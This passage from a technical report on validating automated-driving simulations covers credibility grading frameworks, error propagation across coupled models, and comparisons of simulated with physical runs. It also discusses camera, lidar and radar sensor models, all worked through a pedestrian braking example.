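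Whether a particular verdict is reliable depends on the margin as well as the grade. With the same grade, a possible error of 0.8 m could reverse the verdict if the pedestrian steps out at 21 m instead of 22 m. Bosch's assessors therefore ask how each weakness could affect the specific decision.

Ahmann and colleagues also let the weakest element set the overall grade, but they grade the phases of the process on three cumulative levels. In the evaluation phase, Level 1 requires an informal comparison and a worst-case estimate of the uncertainty, Level 2 requires an agreed benchmark and upper and lower limits, and Level 3 requires engineers to quantify the uncertainty fully for agreed inputs. Grading by the weakest element is cautious, but it can lower the overall grade for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. For example, Level 3 of the requirements phase requires a standard file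 format, so a developer with excellent track data and a plain-text list of requirements would stay at Level 2. A wrong friction requirement would still pass the format check if it were in the correct format.

### Records and exchange between companies

Two years after the pedestrian test, an investigator might ask where the friction value came from. Traceability means they can follow recorded links from the result to the run, the parameter, the tyre measurement and the person who approved it.

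SET Level created a file format, Simulation Task Meta Data, that lists the inputs, procedure, outputs and reasons for choices at each step of the simulation and modelling processes. It can also link one step to another. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, presents the Credible Simulation Process in its short account *SETLevel* as an important reference for the traceability of scenario-based tests. Atak, Fricke and colleagues (2022) proposed building the process into the systems companies already use to manage their simulation data.

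Records matter most when a model comes from another company. A brake supplier will usually deliver its model as a sealed file that runs without revealing its equations, which protects the supplier's know-how but also hides the model's assumptions. In the scheme that Ahmann and colleagues propose, the car maker first determines the credibility level it needs and agrees with the supplier on checks and thresholds. The supplier then delivers the model with its documentation. Software runs the checks after every change and gives the developers feedback, and the finished package gets a unique identifier that links it to its credibility grade.

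Some checks need an expert's opinion, which the expert signs digitally so that the customer can confirm who gave it. The signature doesn't show that the opinion is right. An investigator could learn nothing about the friction value from the paper's sample judgement, "The func is fine".

IRT SystemX, a French research institute, uses a questionnaire between car makers and suppliers. Barbedienne and colleagues describe it as covering robustness, uncertainty, verification, validation and use. The minimum score for each depends on the criticality of the simulation, the design stage and whether the model will become part of a larger simulation.

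### What stays valid after a change

A grade applies to one version of a simulation for one purpose. Barbedienne and colleagues note that, under NASA's current standard, engineers have to review the requirements with every modification. prostep ivip also asks companies to check, whenever an assumption or operating condition changes, whether earlier results still hold. Repeating every physical test after every change would make simulation pointless, so engineers need to know which earlier comparisons with physical tests are still valid.

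If only the simulator changes, engineers can rerun the simulation and compare it with the existing physical recordings. If the real car changes, they may need new recordings, but only of the parts that the change affects. The table applies this reasoning to the pedestrian test.

| Change | Evidence that remains usable | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the simulation software | All track recordings | The simulated half of every comparison |
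| New type of camera | Braking tests | Comparisons of images, detections and detection delay |
| New type of tyre | Image and detection comparisons | Braking tests on each surface |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Braking tests and raw camera recordings | Detector runs on real and synthetic images, and the closed-loop tests |
| ODD extended to night driving | Daylight comparisons, for daylight only | Camera and detector comparisons in the dark |

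If engineers adjust the new simulator until it matches the old recordings, those recordings are no longer an independent check, so the engineers have to hold some back beforehand or make new ones. In a closed-loop test, changing one component can also affect how others are used. If a new camera detects pedestrians later, for example, the car may brake harder or in situations outside the braking model's validated range, even though the brakes haven't changed. Engineers can trace which comparisons depended on the old camera only if someone recorded those links.

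### Grades that companies give themselves

Barbedienne and colleagues object that the frameworks, including NASA's and prostep ivip's, are largely declarative, meaning that the grades depend on what companies report about themselves. Outsiders have few ways to verify those reports. The problem is most serious with suppliers, who may deliver a sealed model and a favourable questionnaire. Several of the researchers work for car makers and suppliers, including Renault and Stellantis, so the complaint comes partly from the frameworks' intended users.

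There are partial remedies. ZF's board separates the author of an assessment from its judges, although both work for ZF. The automated checks by Ahmann and colleagues can show that two models fit together and that the required documents exist, but not that the supplier measured friction on a representative road. intacs, which certifies assessors of development processes, has a working group on an assessment model for simulation processes, with training material and exams. Such assessors could check whether a company follows its process, but a company can do so and still use the wrong friction value. Regulators also examine simulation evidence. The car maker's best protection is to install the supplier's brakes, repeat a few stops and compare the distances with the model's predictions.

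It is also unclear how well the grades predict accuracy. The prostep ivip papers argue for their criteria from engineering practice and do not test whether simulations with higher grades make smaller errors. *On the factors influencing confidence in models and simulations for decision-making* cites the view that an objective assessment needs an empirically validated set of factors that influence confidence and the relationships between them. Companies also use different factors. One of ZF's four is calibration, the tuning of a model to measurements, while prostep ivip uses staff qualifications instead. In April 2026, Lingegowda, Mahalanabish and colleagues still described an industry-wide standard as the goal of Bosch's work, so "Level 3" may mean different things at different companies.

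### Credible parts and the credibility of the whole

Barbedienne and colleagues' second objection is that the frameworks grade single models, while engineers make decisions with many connected models. Errors that are acceptable in each model can be unacceptable in combination, as the small errors in delay and deceleration were in the pedestrian test.

Suppose that the car maker accepts a detection model with a delay error of up to 0.04 s, a brake model with another 0.04 s, and a tyre model that overstates the deceleration by about 2%. Each delay adds up to 0.56 m to the real stopping distance, and the tyre error adds 0.28 m. Each error uses less than half of the 1.3 m margin, but together they can add 1.4 m, in which case the real car hits the pedestrian. If the errors were independent, all three would be unlikely to reach their limits in the same direction, and their combined effect would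 typically be about 0.8 m. They would not be independent if they shared a cause, such as a frosty morning that slows both the electronics and the brake fluid.

Connecting the models can introduce new errors. If the brake model passes its output to the vehicle model every 0.01 s, the car may travel 0.14 m on outdated information. Rude and colleagues explain that separating these coupling errors from modelling errors requires an equivalent simulation built as a single program, which engineers generally don't have. They add that a coupled simulation can become numerically unstable even if each part is stable.

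Taking the lowest grade among the parts doesn't solve this problem, because that grade is at best an upper limit for the whole. Ahmann and colleagues also require the car maker to take the assembled simulation through every phase, including validation. This is feasible for stopping distance because engineers can brake the complete car on a track. But Barbedienne and colleagues point out that reference data for a whole assembly often do not exist, especially early in a design or when companies cannot share test results.

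Sensitivity analysis is one way to estimate how much each model matters to the final result. It varies the parameters and measures the effect on the output. The Morris method, for example, changes one parameter at a time from several random starting points, and needs 210 runs for 20 parameters and 10 starting points. But it ranks individual parameters, and a model with many weak parameters may still matter a great deal as a whole. Statistical methods that need only a single run assume linear relationships, but braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

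The approach Barbedienne and colleagues find most promising borrows from neural network research, where researchers remove parts of a network to see what changes. Removing the brake model would leave the vehicle model without an input, so they suggest replacing a model with a simplified or degraded version instead. When Lambertenghi and colleagues did something similar, giving their small car's planner the true positions of the obstacles, all its failures disappeared. In the pedestrian test, an engineer could replace the detection model with one that responds 0.1 s later and see how many passes turn into failures. This would help the engineer choose what to test next on the track, but it would not reveal an effect that all the models leave out, such as that of the road surface. Barbedienne and colleagues conclude that a complete method for judging an assembled simulation does not yet exist.

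## Comparing simulated runs with physical runs

Engineers can check an assembled braking simulation with a matched test, in which they run the same scenario physically and in simulation and compare the results. This is the most direct evidence that a simulator is accurate enough, but it covers only the conditions in which someone has driven. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2022), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite an estimate that one set of driving scenarios would still require about 120 million test cases after a method for reducing their number. They warn that the estimate rests on many assumptions, but even a far smaller number would be too many to run on a test track. A developer therefore has to choose a few matched tests and decide how far their results extend.

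### Running a matched test

Suppose engineers run the pedestrian test on a track first, then match it in simulation. A soft dummy moves into the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, while instruments record the positions of both, the car's speed and the brake command. The engineers then rebuild the run as a digital twin, using measurements of the road, car and dummy. The twin has to reproduce what happened, including any departure from the plan. If the dummy started 0.2 s late but the simulated pedestrian starts on time, the comparison mixes simulator error with the effect of the different start times. The engineers repeat both the physical and the simulated run several times, put the recordings on a common clock, and compare the motion and the verdicts.

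In *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions*, Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022) turn measurements from a real drive into a simulation scenario, so that the virtual car meets the same conditions and surroundings as the real one. They then score how similarly the two cars behave, using some metrics that measure one quantity and others that combine several. Engineers can use the scores to compare scenarios, or to see which of several simulation set-ups comes closest to reality. They cannot tell from a similarity score alone whether the closest set-up would give the right verdict.

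Engineers can also start in the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a digital twin of part of GoMentum Station, a California test site, from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In their scenario, an automated car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates and walks on. The cases differ in when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. Software sampled these values, simulated each case and measured how close the car came to violating a safety requirement. The researchers then selected representative safe and unsafe cases and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

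Starting with simulated runs and repeating them physically is an efficient way to learn whether simulated failures are real. This approach is less likely to expose a hazard that the simulator leaves out, because the test cases come from the simulator. A recorded drive can include effects that nobody thought to model, but it will seldom contain many near-collisions.

The simulated and physical runs in a matched test can share an error, whichever comes first. Fremont and colleagues used the same detailed road map in the simulator and in the real car. A misplaced lane line on that map would affect both runs, so comparing them might not reveal it. Zhang, in *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a report for the British organisation Zenzic, proposes checking the scenery separately by comparing laser scans of a real place with its digital twin. Zhang suggests that comparing trajectories may be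 enough for vehicles and traffic, but that simulated sensor output may need to be checked for realism.

### How two small errors use up a 2 m margin

Suppose now that the simulated car has a delay of 0.5 s and brakes at 8.0 m/s², while the real car has a delay of 0.6 s and brakes at 7.2 m/s². The real car's extra stopping distance is:

Δd = v × Δt + (v²/2) × (1/a_real − 1/a_sim)

Here Δt is the unmodelled delay, and a_real and a_sim are the two decelerations. At 50 km/h, the errors contribute almost equally.

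| | Simulated car | Real car | Extra real distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.4 m |
| Deceleration | 8.0 m/s² | 7.2 m/s² | 1.3 m |
| Stopping distance | 19.0 m | 21.7 m | 2.7 m |

If the pedestrian is 21 m away, the simulated car stops 2 m short. The real car needs 21.7 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. Either error alone would have left a margin of at least 0.6 m, so a matched test of only the brakes or only the delay would not have changed the conclusion that the car stops in time.

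The total error also depends on speed, because the delay error grows in proportion to speed and the braking error with its square. At 30 km/h the two errors add 1.3 m, which a 2 m margin covers. At 70 km/h they add 4.6 m, more than twice that margin. Engineers who ran their matched tests at 30 km/h could therefore wrongly conclude that a 2 m margin is also enough at 50 km/h.

### Measuring differences in motion

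A simulated stopping distance can match the measured one because two errors cancel out. Comparing the whole run gives engineers a better chance of finding the cause of an error. In 2022, Steimle and colleagues wrote that experts commonly compare graphs of simulated and measured data by eye. They objected that this judgement is subjective and usually provides no objective evidence that the results are valid enough for a safety decision.

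A common alternative is the root-mean-square trajectory error:

trajectory error = √[ (1/N) × Σ |x_sim(tᵢ) − x_real(tᵢ)|² ]

Here x_sim and x_real are the positions of the simulated and real cars at each of N moments tᵢ. The result is in metres and depends on choices that a report may not mention, such as when the recording starts. In the braking example, the trajectory error is 1.4 m if the recording runs from the pedestrian's first step until the real car stops. If it also includes the ten seconds before, when both cars drove identically, the error falls to 0.6 m. The same simulator could therefore pass or fail a limit of 0.8 m. Neither value equals the 2.7 m that determines whether the car hits the pedestrian.

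Engineers also need to align the recordings at an event outside the system under test, such as the pedestrian's first step, so that the extra 0.1 s of delay remains visible. If they align them at the moment the brakes start to act, they remove the delay error and find a difference in stopping distance of only 1.3 m.

Some measures ignore timing by design. If a person walks along one path and a dog along another, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance between the paths is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. It works well for checking whether two cars took the same route around an obstacle. But it is zero if the real car follows the simulated car's path one second later, even though a pedestrian might have stepped into the path during that second.

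### Separating run-to-run variation from model error

Even on one track on one morning, a real car does not stop at the same point every time. Run-to-run variation is the spread among repeated runs of a scenario in one setting. Model error is a systematic difference between the simulator and reality. Engineers can estimate the systematic difference in average stopping distance, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from the repeated runs:

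difference in means = mean_real − mean_sim

standard error = √( s_real²/n_real + s_sim²/n_sim )

Here s is the standard deviation of each set of runs and n is the number of runs. More runs reduce the standard error, but the difference in means converges to the model error.

Average values can agree when the spreads do not. The area between the two outcome distributions captures both kinds of difference:

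area = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx

F(x) is the share of runs that stopped within x metres. When both sets have the same number of runs, engineers can calculate the area by sorting each set, pairing the values in order, and averaging the absolute differences. The table gives two invented examples of five runs each.

| | Simulated stopping distances (m) | Real stopping distances (m) | Difference in means | Area |
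|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator stops too soon | 18.9, 19.0, 19.0, 19.0, 19.1 | 21.2, 21.5, 21.7, 21.9, 22.3 | 2.7 m | 2.7 m |
| Simulator varies too little | 20.7 in every run | 19.9, 20.3, 20.7, 21.1, 21.5 | 0 m | 0.5 m |

In the upper row, the standard error is about 0.2 m, so run-to-run variation cannot plausibly explain a 2.7 m difference. In the lower row, the simulator is right on average, but with the pedestrian at 21 m, the simulated car always passes while the real car fails in two of its five runs.

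In an experiment with a small car and its digital twin, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco also found that software simulation underestimated real variability. When they repeated identical left-turn commands, the real car's turning radius had a standard deviation of 0.07 m, while the simulated car's was zero to the precision they report.

The area has two drawbacks for a safety argument. It has no sign, so a simulated car that stops 0.5 m too soon scores the same as one that stops 0.5 m too late, although only the first error gives false confidence. It is also almost never zero for small samples, even between two sets of runs of the same real car. Engineers can measure this background level by comparing two sets of physical runs, and treat only a clearly larger area as evidence of model error.

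### Comparing verdicts

If the developer needs only a pass or fail result, engineers can count how often the simulated and physical verdicts agree. For n matched scenarios, a two-by-two table shows the number with each combination of simulated and physical verdicts as a, b, c and d.

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | a (agreement) | b (false confidence) |
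| Fails in simulation | c (false alarm) | d (agreement) |

The overall agreement is (a + d)/n, which counts both kinds of error equally. The share of simulated passes that fail in reality is b/(a + b), and the share of simulated failures that pass in reality is c/(c + d). A safety assessor may also want b/(b + d), the share of real failures that the simulator missed.

Fremont and colleagues found that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other 37.5% were false alarms. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and the other 6.7% were cases of false confidence. These shares describe one intersection, one car and cases that the researchers selected, so a different mix of easy and difficult cases would change them. The samples are also small. The 62.5% figure comes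 from eight runs and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 25% to 92%, even if all the runs were independent.

Verdicts also vary from run to run. Suppose a car fails a scenario in half of its real runs. Two real runs will then have different verdicts half the time, and even a perfect simulator will match a real run only half the time. For scenarios like this, comparing failure rates over repeated runs makes more sense than comparing single verdicts.

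A simulator can also give different results when the same scenario is repeated. In their 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues call this flakiness and treat it as a separate problem from the reality gap, although it makes the gap harder to measure. The system under test can also cause variation. Fremont and colleagues saw repeated simulations of the same case differ because the driving software was not deterministic, although these differences were smaller than those between the simulator and the track. A developer who runs a scenario only once may miss a frequent failure. If the simulated car fails 30% of the time, a single run passes 70% of the time, but ten runs all pass only about 3% of the time.

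### Do failures transfer to small physical cars?

Full-size track tests are expensive, and researchers cannot safely crash a real car dozens of times. Some therefore use small cars with real cameras, motors and computers. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) examined whether test results transfer between a physical Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle, and a virtual version. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it in their mapping as evidence that simulated failures may transfer only partially to the matching physical vehicle.

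Their own later experiment measured both motion and failures. Cameras around the track located the small car to within a millimetre, so measurement error was negligible. The table compares each type of test with reality on two courses. The easy course had both obstacles on straight sections, while the hard course had an obstacle on a bend.

| Driving system and course | Type of test | Fréchet distance from the real path | Failures in this test | Failures in reality |
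|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | Software simulation | 0.53 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | Software simulation | 3.25 m | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | Mixed reality | 0.30 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, easy | Software simulation | 0.31 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | Software simulation | 1.37 m | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, hard | Vehicle-in-the-loop | 1.49 m | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
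| Modular, hard | Mixed reality | 0.84 m | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Larger path differences tended to accompany wrong failure counts, but the table does not establish a safe threshold. The count was right at a difference of 0.84 m and wrong at 1.37 m, and a developer would not know in advance where between them to set the limit. A matching count can also come from different failures. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the modular system hit a different obstacle and left the lane at a different place than in reality. Its 2 failures in 8 looked closer to reality than the 0 in 8 of software simulation, partly because of failures that did not match the real ones.

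Chance could more easily explain the modular system's result than the end-to-end system's. If software simulation and reality had the same underlying failure rate, four failures in 16 runs would all occur in simulation or all in reality about 8% of the time. The end-to-end system's 5-to-0 split would occur less than 1% of the time. The researchers also kept driving the real car until it had succeeded at least four times, so the number of runs depended on their outcomes, which makes the real failure rate harder to estimate.

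The braking results show why engineers should compare more than the final distance. The twin stopped in nearly the same distance as the real car, but it began braking at about 0.29 m/s, against 0.43 m/s for the real car. This implies that the twin braked only about half as hard. At equal speeds, its stopping distance would probably have been much longer than the real car's.

The vehicle-in-the-loop tests showed almost no difference in turning radius. The set-up copied the real car's measured position into the simulator about a hundred times a second, so the result mainly shows that the copying worked and provides little evidence about the quality of any vehicle model.

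### How much detail the vehicle model needs

When simulated and real motion differ, whether a more detailed vehicle model is needed may depend on the test case. Steimle and colleagues describe a choice between a single-track model, which merges each pair of left and right wheels into one, and a more complex double-track model, which keeps them separate. A single-track model can be adequate for a straight stop on an even, dry road if its delay and deceleration are right. If the right wheels are on ice and the left wheels are on dry asphalt, merging them removes the difference in braking force that makes the car turn.

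According to the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, Sagmeister and colleagues compared vehicle models with real driving data and examined how simplifying the model changes the evaluation of a motion controller in closed-loop simulation. Such a study can show which details matter for a particular controller and manoeuvre, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that it does not show that more detail always makes test conclusions more reliable.

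Adding detail to one part of a simulation also does not correct errors in other parts. Once the small car's planner received the true obstacle positions, it stopped failing on the hard course, and the gap between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. A better tyre model would not have helped.

### When simulators disagree

Comparing one simulator with another is tempting because running a second simulator costs far less than a track test. *SimFusion* ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using two driving systems. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both.

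High agreement between simulated and physical runs can mean very little when most scenarios are easy to pass. The percentages of scenarios below are calculated from the published precision and recall figures.

| Overall agreement | Passes in both | Fails in both | Fails only in the simple simulator | Fails only in the detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.5% | 76.8 | 1.7 | 16.6 | 5.0 |
| 62.3% | 60.5 | 1.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

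If the two simulators' verdicts had been unrelated, with the same share of failures in each, they would have agreed in about 77% and 67% of the scenarios. By this measure, the simple simulator provided almost no information about which scenarios would fail in the detailed one. The published figures are not fully consistent. According to the text, the simple simulator had more missed failures than false alarms, but the precision and recall figures imply the reverse and appear to swap the two driving systems. These inconsistencies do not change the comparison with chance. Because some of the scenarios came from a search for failures, their mix does not represent ordinary driving.

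*SimFusion* trains a classifier on the paired runs to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether the two simulators will agree. The tool runs a scenario in the simple simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise uses the detailed one. In equal search time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search using the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches that used only the simple simulator made 3,675 tests and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed.

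The researchers also checked a small sample of the classifier's predictions during the search. For emergency braking, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.87 in the training evaluation to 0.74. For lane changes, it stayed about the same, at 0.75 and 0.76. A method that decides which tests can skip the better simulator therefore needs to be checked in each scenario during the search.

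### Why agreement between simulators is not agreement with reality

*SimFusion* counts a failure as confirmed when it occurs in the detailed simulator. This is a reasonable way to compare search methods, but the comparison included no physical car.

Other tools use several simulators together. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe Digital Siblings, which combines predictions from different simulators, and MultiSim, which searches for failures across them. Digital Siblings was evaluated against a digital twin of a small car, so its reference was also virtual. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the reported benefits do not establish that simulators that agree with each other also match physical outcomes, and that it is still an open question how dependencies between simulators affect the predictions.

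The braking example shows why it matters whether simulators' errors are independent. Suppose two simulators from different companies both assume a deceleration of 8.0 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, perhaps because both teams used the same tyre data and brake specification. Both simulated cars stop 2 m short of the pedestrian, but the real car hits the pedestrian. If each simulator passes 10% of the scenarios that the real car fails, and their errors are independent, both will pass only 1% of those scenarios. If the errors have the same source, both could pass 10%, and adding a third simulator with the same tyre data would not help.

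Discarding failures that occur in only one simulator can therefore remove correct results. If a third simulator had the correct values of 7.2 m/s² and 0.6 s, it would be the only one to produce a collision, and a majority vote would dismiss that collision as an artefact. Disagreement shows that at least one simulator is wrong or that the outcome varies from run to run, so the scenarios in which simulators disagree are good candidates for the next physical tests.

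### What published studies compare

Few published studies measure enough to trace how a wrong delay leads to a longer stopping distance and then to a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and grouped the metrics into four families. Sensor or perception comparisons appeared in 107 studies, comparisons of driving behaviour or trajectories in 96, vehicle dynamics in 37, and safety outcomes such as collisions in 34.

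| Number of metric families | Studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| At least two | 61 |
| At least three | 9 |
| All four | 3 |

One of the three is the study by Stadler and colleagues. According to the mapping, its metrics range from detection accuracy and speed to acceleration and collisions. Measuring all four families does not necessarily show that an error in one caused a change in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies established such links.

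Direct or matched comparisons appeared in 132 studies, but only eight reported a pass or fail rate or how often the system disengaged, and 26 reported collision rates. The "real" reference was often not fully physical. Its scene, sensing and vehicle control were all real in 55 studies, 50 of which included physical experiments. Of all 235 studies, 188 published no code, data or other materials, so outsiders usually cannot recheck the pairs of runs or reuse them, for instance to correct estimates of crash risk.

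The mapping covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports, so car makers may hold better evidence than it shows. For published work, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report the full two-by-two table, with routine scenarios separated from those close to the pass threshold. Almost any simulator gives the right verdict for a pedestrian at 60 m, so a developer could raise the agreement rate by adding such cases without correcting the simulator's error for the pedestrian at 21 m.

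## Validating camera, lidar and radar models

Paired runs can show that a simulated car and a real one behave differently without showing why. In the small-car experiment, the cause was perception, so engineers also have to check the simulated sensors' output, for instance when a pedestrian stands 22 m ahead.

A sensor model calculates what a camera, lidar or radar would measure in a virtual scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that errors can come from the scene as well as from the sensor model. They compare a camera recording with a similar simulated image. The two differ in general appearance and in three things a better lens model would not correct: vehicle shape, road markings and road users.

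### Camera models

A conventional renderer calculates how much light reaches each pixel from the surfaces in the scene. In a real camera, the lens also blurs and distorts the image, and headlights or a low sun cause flare. During the exposure, moving objects smear and bright areas saturate. The camera's software then brightens, sharpens and compresses the image, usually by methods that the manufacturer keeps secret. Simple camera models leave out some of these effects or apply the same settings in all conditions.

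Noise shows when such an omission matters. A pixel converts light into electrons, and the random variation in their number is roughly:

noise = √(N + r²)

Here N is the average number of electrons and r is the noise that the electronics add. Suppose that by day a pedestrian's coat produces 10,000 electrons per pixel and the wall behind it 12,000. The difference is about 20 times the noise. At night, with 100 and 120 electrons, it is only twice the noise, even if the electronics add none. A noise-free renderer draws an equally clean outline in both cases, so a detector may find the pedestrian in the simulated night and miss them in the real one. Motion blur makes the problem worse. If the camera needs 30 ms to collect enough light, a person running at 3 m/s moves 9 cm during the exposure, a large part of the width of a leg.

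### Lidar models

A lidar emits laser pulses and calculates distances from the time they take to return. The simplest model casts one infinitely thin ray per pulse and records the first surface it hits. A real beam widens with distance. With a spread of 0.1°, it is about 4 cm across at 22 m and 17 cm at 100 m, so part of a pulse can hit a pedestrian's arm and the rest a van behind. According to *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026), more advanced simulators use several rays per pulse to approximate how the energy spreads across the beam and can detect more than one return.

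The strength of a return, which engineers call its intensity, determines whether the sensor registers it at all. For a matt surface larger than the beam:

received power ∝ P × ρ × cos θ × e^(−2αR) / R²

P is the emitted power, ρ the share of light the surface reflects, θ the angle at which the beam strikes it, α the loss in the air and R the distance. If a lidar's maximum range is 200 m for a surface that reflects 40% of the light, its maximum range in clear air is about 70 m for a coat that reflects 5%. A ray-casting model that ignores intensity returns a point from both surfaces, even when the coat is too far away for the real lidar to detect.

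Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *LiDARsim* that a real lidar returned about 10% fewer points than a ray-cast version of the same scenes, for example because window glass lets most rays through. *PyGemini* (2025), a software framework for autonomous vessels, models lost returns by calculating each ray's intensity from the beam's spread, the surface, the distance and the atmosphere, and dropping any ray whose intensity is below an adjustable threshold.

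The calculation is only as accurate as its reflectance values. *NIDAR* (2026) notes that simulators built on graphics engines commonly use handcrafted values. It instead estimates intensity from ordinary colour images, on the hypothesis that a material's visible appearance gives clues to how it reflects near-infrared light. These clues are imperfect, because a coat that looks black to a camera may reflect infrared well, and *NIDAR* distinguishes its estimates from calibrated intensity. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns materials to labelled objects and takes their reflectance from a NASA library, but a label such as "person" does not identify the fabric of a coat.

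*Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) randomly varies how surfaces reflect light and tunes the variation until the average lidar intensity is about 0.3, comparable to that of KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. Matching the average suits training data, where variety helps, but in a safety test it doesn't show whether a particular dark coat at 60 m would return any points.

### Radar models

A radar emits radio waves and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. The received power grows with the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, and falls with the fourth power of distance. A pedestrian's cross-section is typically less than a tenth of a car's, so the reflection from a parked car can mask a person beside it. A model that assigns each type of object a fixed cross-section leaves out the variation that occurs as an object turns or a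 pedestrian's limbs move.

Multiple reflections are also hard to model. A wave that bounces between a car and a wall can create a ghost object where there is nothing. Reflections from the road interfere with the direct wave. For a radar 0.5 m above the road and a reflecting point 1 m high at 22 m, the path via the road is 4.5 cm longer than the direct path, or about 12 wavelengths at 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radars. Driving one metre closer changes that difference by about half a wavelength, so waves that reinforced each other can now cancel. A model that follows only the direct path misses this effect and shows the signal getting steadily stronger as the car approaches.

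*RadarTwin* (2026) compares simulated and real radar data indoors, using household objects on a turntable and a moving rover. The simulation put the targets at the right distance and ranked the materials correctly by brightness. The real recordings contained denser clutter from unmodelled fixtures, and a filled bottle was brighter than in simulation because of the liquid inside. Both errors come from the virtual scene, and a street has far more unmodelled objects than a laboratory.

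### Raw signals, detections and object lists

A sensor model can imitate the sensor alone or the sensor together with some of the software that interprets its data. The more of that software the model imitates, the less of the real software the test includes.

| Output of the model | Real software in the test | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals, such as pixels or lidar scans | Detection, tracking and planning | Claims about the whole software, if engineers have validated the signals |
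| Detections, such as boxes around possible pedestrians | Tracking and planning | Claims about how the software handles missed and false detections, if their frequency and timing are realistic |
| Object lists, with positions and speeds | Planning | Claims about planning with the information supplied |

Models with the same output also differ in realism. Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues (2019) define several kinds in *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models*. A ground-truth model only converts the positions of everything in the scene into the sensor's coordinates. An idealised model keeps only what lies within the sensor's measurement range and makes no errors. Stochastic models reproduce the overall statistics of real errors, while physical models calculate how each signal travels and aim to get single measurements right. Phenomenological models combine these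 two approaches.

An idealised object list can remove the hazard that a scenario contains. As Rosenberger and colleagues define it, such a list doesn't account for objects hiding one another. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a van for one second before stepping out. The list includes the pedestrian throughout, so the planner can brake a second early, when the car is 14 m further away, and the simulated car stops easily where the real one might not.

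Even a list that handles the van correctly provides no evidence about perception errors, because the test assumes there are none:

P(collision) = P(error) × P(collision | error) + P(no error) × P(collision | no error)

If the car avoids the pedestrian in all 10,000 independent runs with perfect detections, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a collision in such scenarios is below 0.03% when detections are perfect. The runs do not measure the probability of a perception error or its consequences. Manivasagam and colleagues made this criticism in 2020, when most simulators produced behaviour and trajectories and bypassed the perception software.

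The shortcut is still useful for finding planning faults, because if the car hits a pedestrian whose exact position it received, the detector did not cause the collision. The shortcut also suits the tests that Salay and colleagues propose, in which engineers deliberately insert perception errors.

### Validating a lidar model stage by stage

In *Data-driven Derivation of Requirements for a Lidar Sensor Model* (2018), Holder, Rosenberger and colleagues wrote that there were no generally accepted quality criteria for sensor models. A 2024 review, *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving*, found that visual comparison was the most common validation method.

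*Benchmarking and Functional Decomposition of Automotive Lidar Sensor Models* (Rosenberger, Holder and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing real and simulated data at several points inside the sensor system. A lidar's front end emits pulses, receives the reflections and digitises them into a raw scan. Later steps align the scans into a point cloud, group the points, and classify and track the resulting objects. If the raw scans match but the objects don't, the error lies in the later steps. Comparing only the final objects can miss errors that cancel each other out.

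The other 2019 paper from the group tried this on point clouds from a parking area with four parked cars, a wall and a pedestrian pushing a trolley. The measure was the share of grid cells with real points that also contained simulated points:

occupied cells ratio = cells with both real and simulated points / cells with real points

Some of the simulated cars looked much like the real ones. But the ratio got worse with distance, and Rosenberger and colleagues concluded that all the simulations they inspected would fail a requirement for high overlap at long range.

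They also doubted their own measure, because they knew the positions of the car and the objects only to about 10 cm, the size of the grid cells. A lidar detects only the near surface of a pedestrian, so a 10 cm error in the recorded distance can move every point into the next row of cells, and even a perfect model could score close to zero. They suggest making cells at least ten times larger than the position error, but 1 m cells would be too coarse to outline a person. They therefore added a check of the reference measurements before any comparison with the simulation. Engineers should also repeat each scenario and compare the spread of the results, and they should validate a model on different scenarios from those used to tune it. They can then claim at most "sample validity", meaning that a systematic attempt to refute the model on selected cases has failed.

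Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, chose a measure that tolerates small position errors. They count the lidar points inside a box around an object and compare the average counts at each distance:

score = max(0, 1 − average of |simulated count − real count| / real count)

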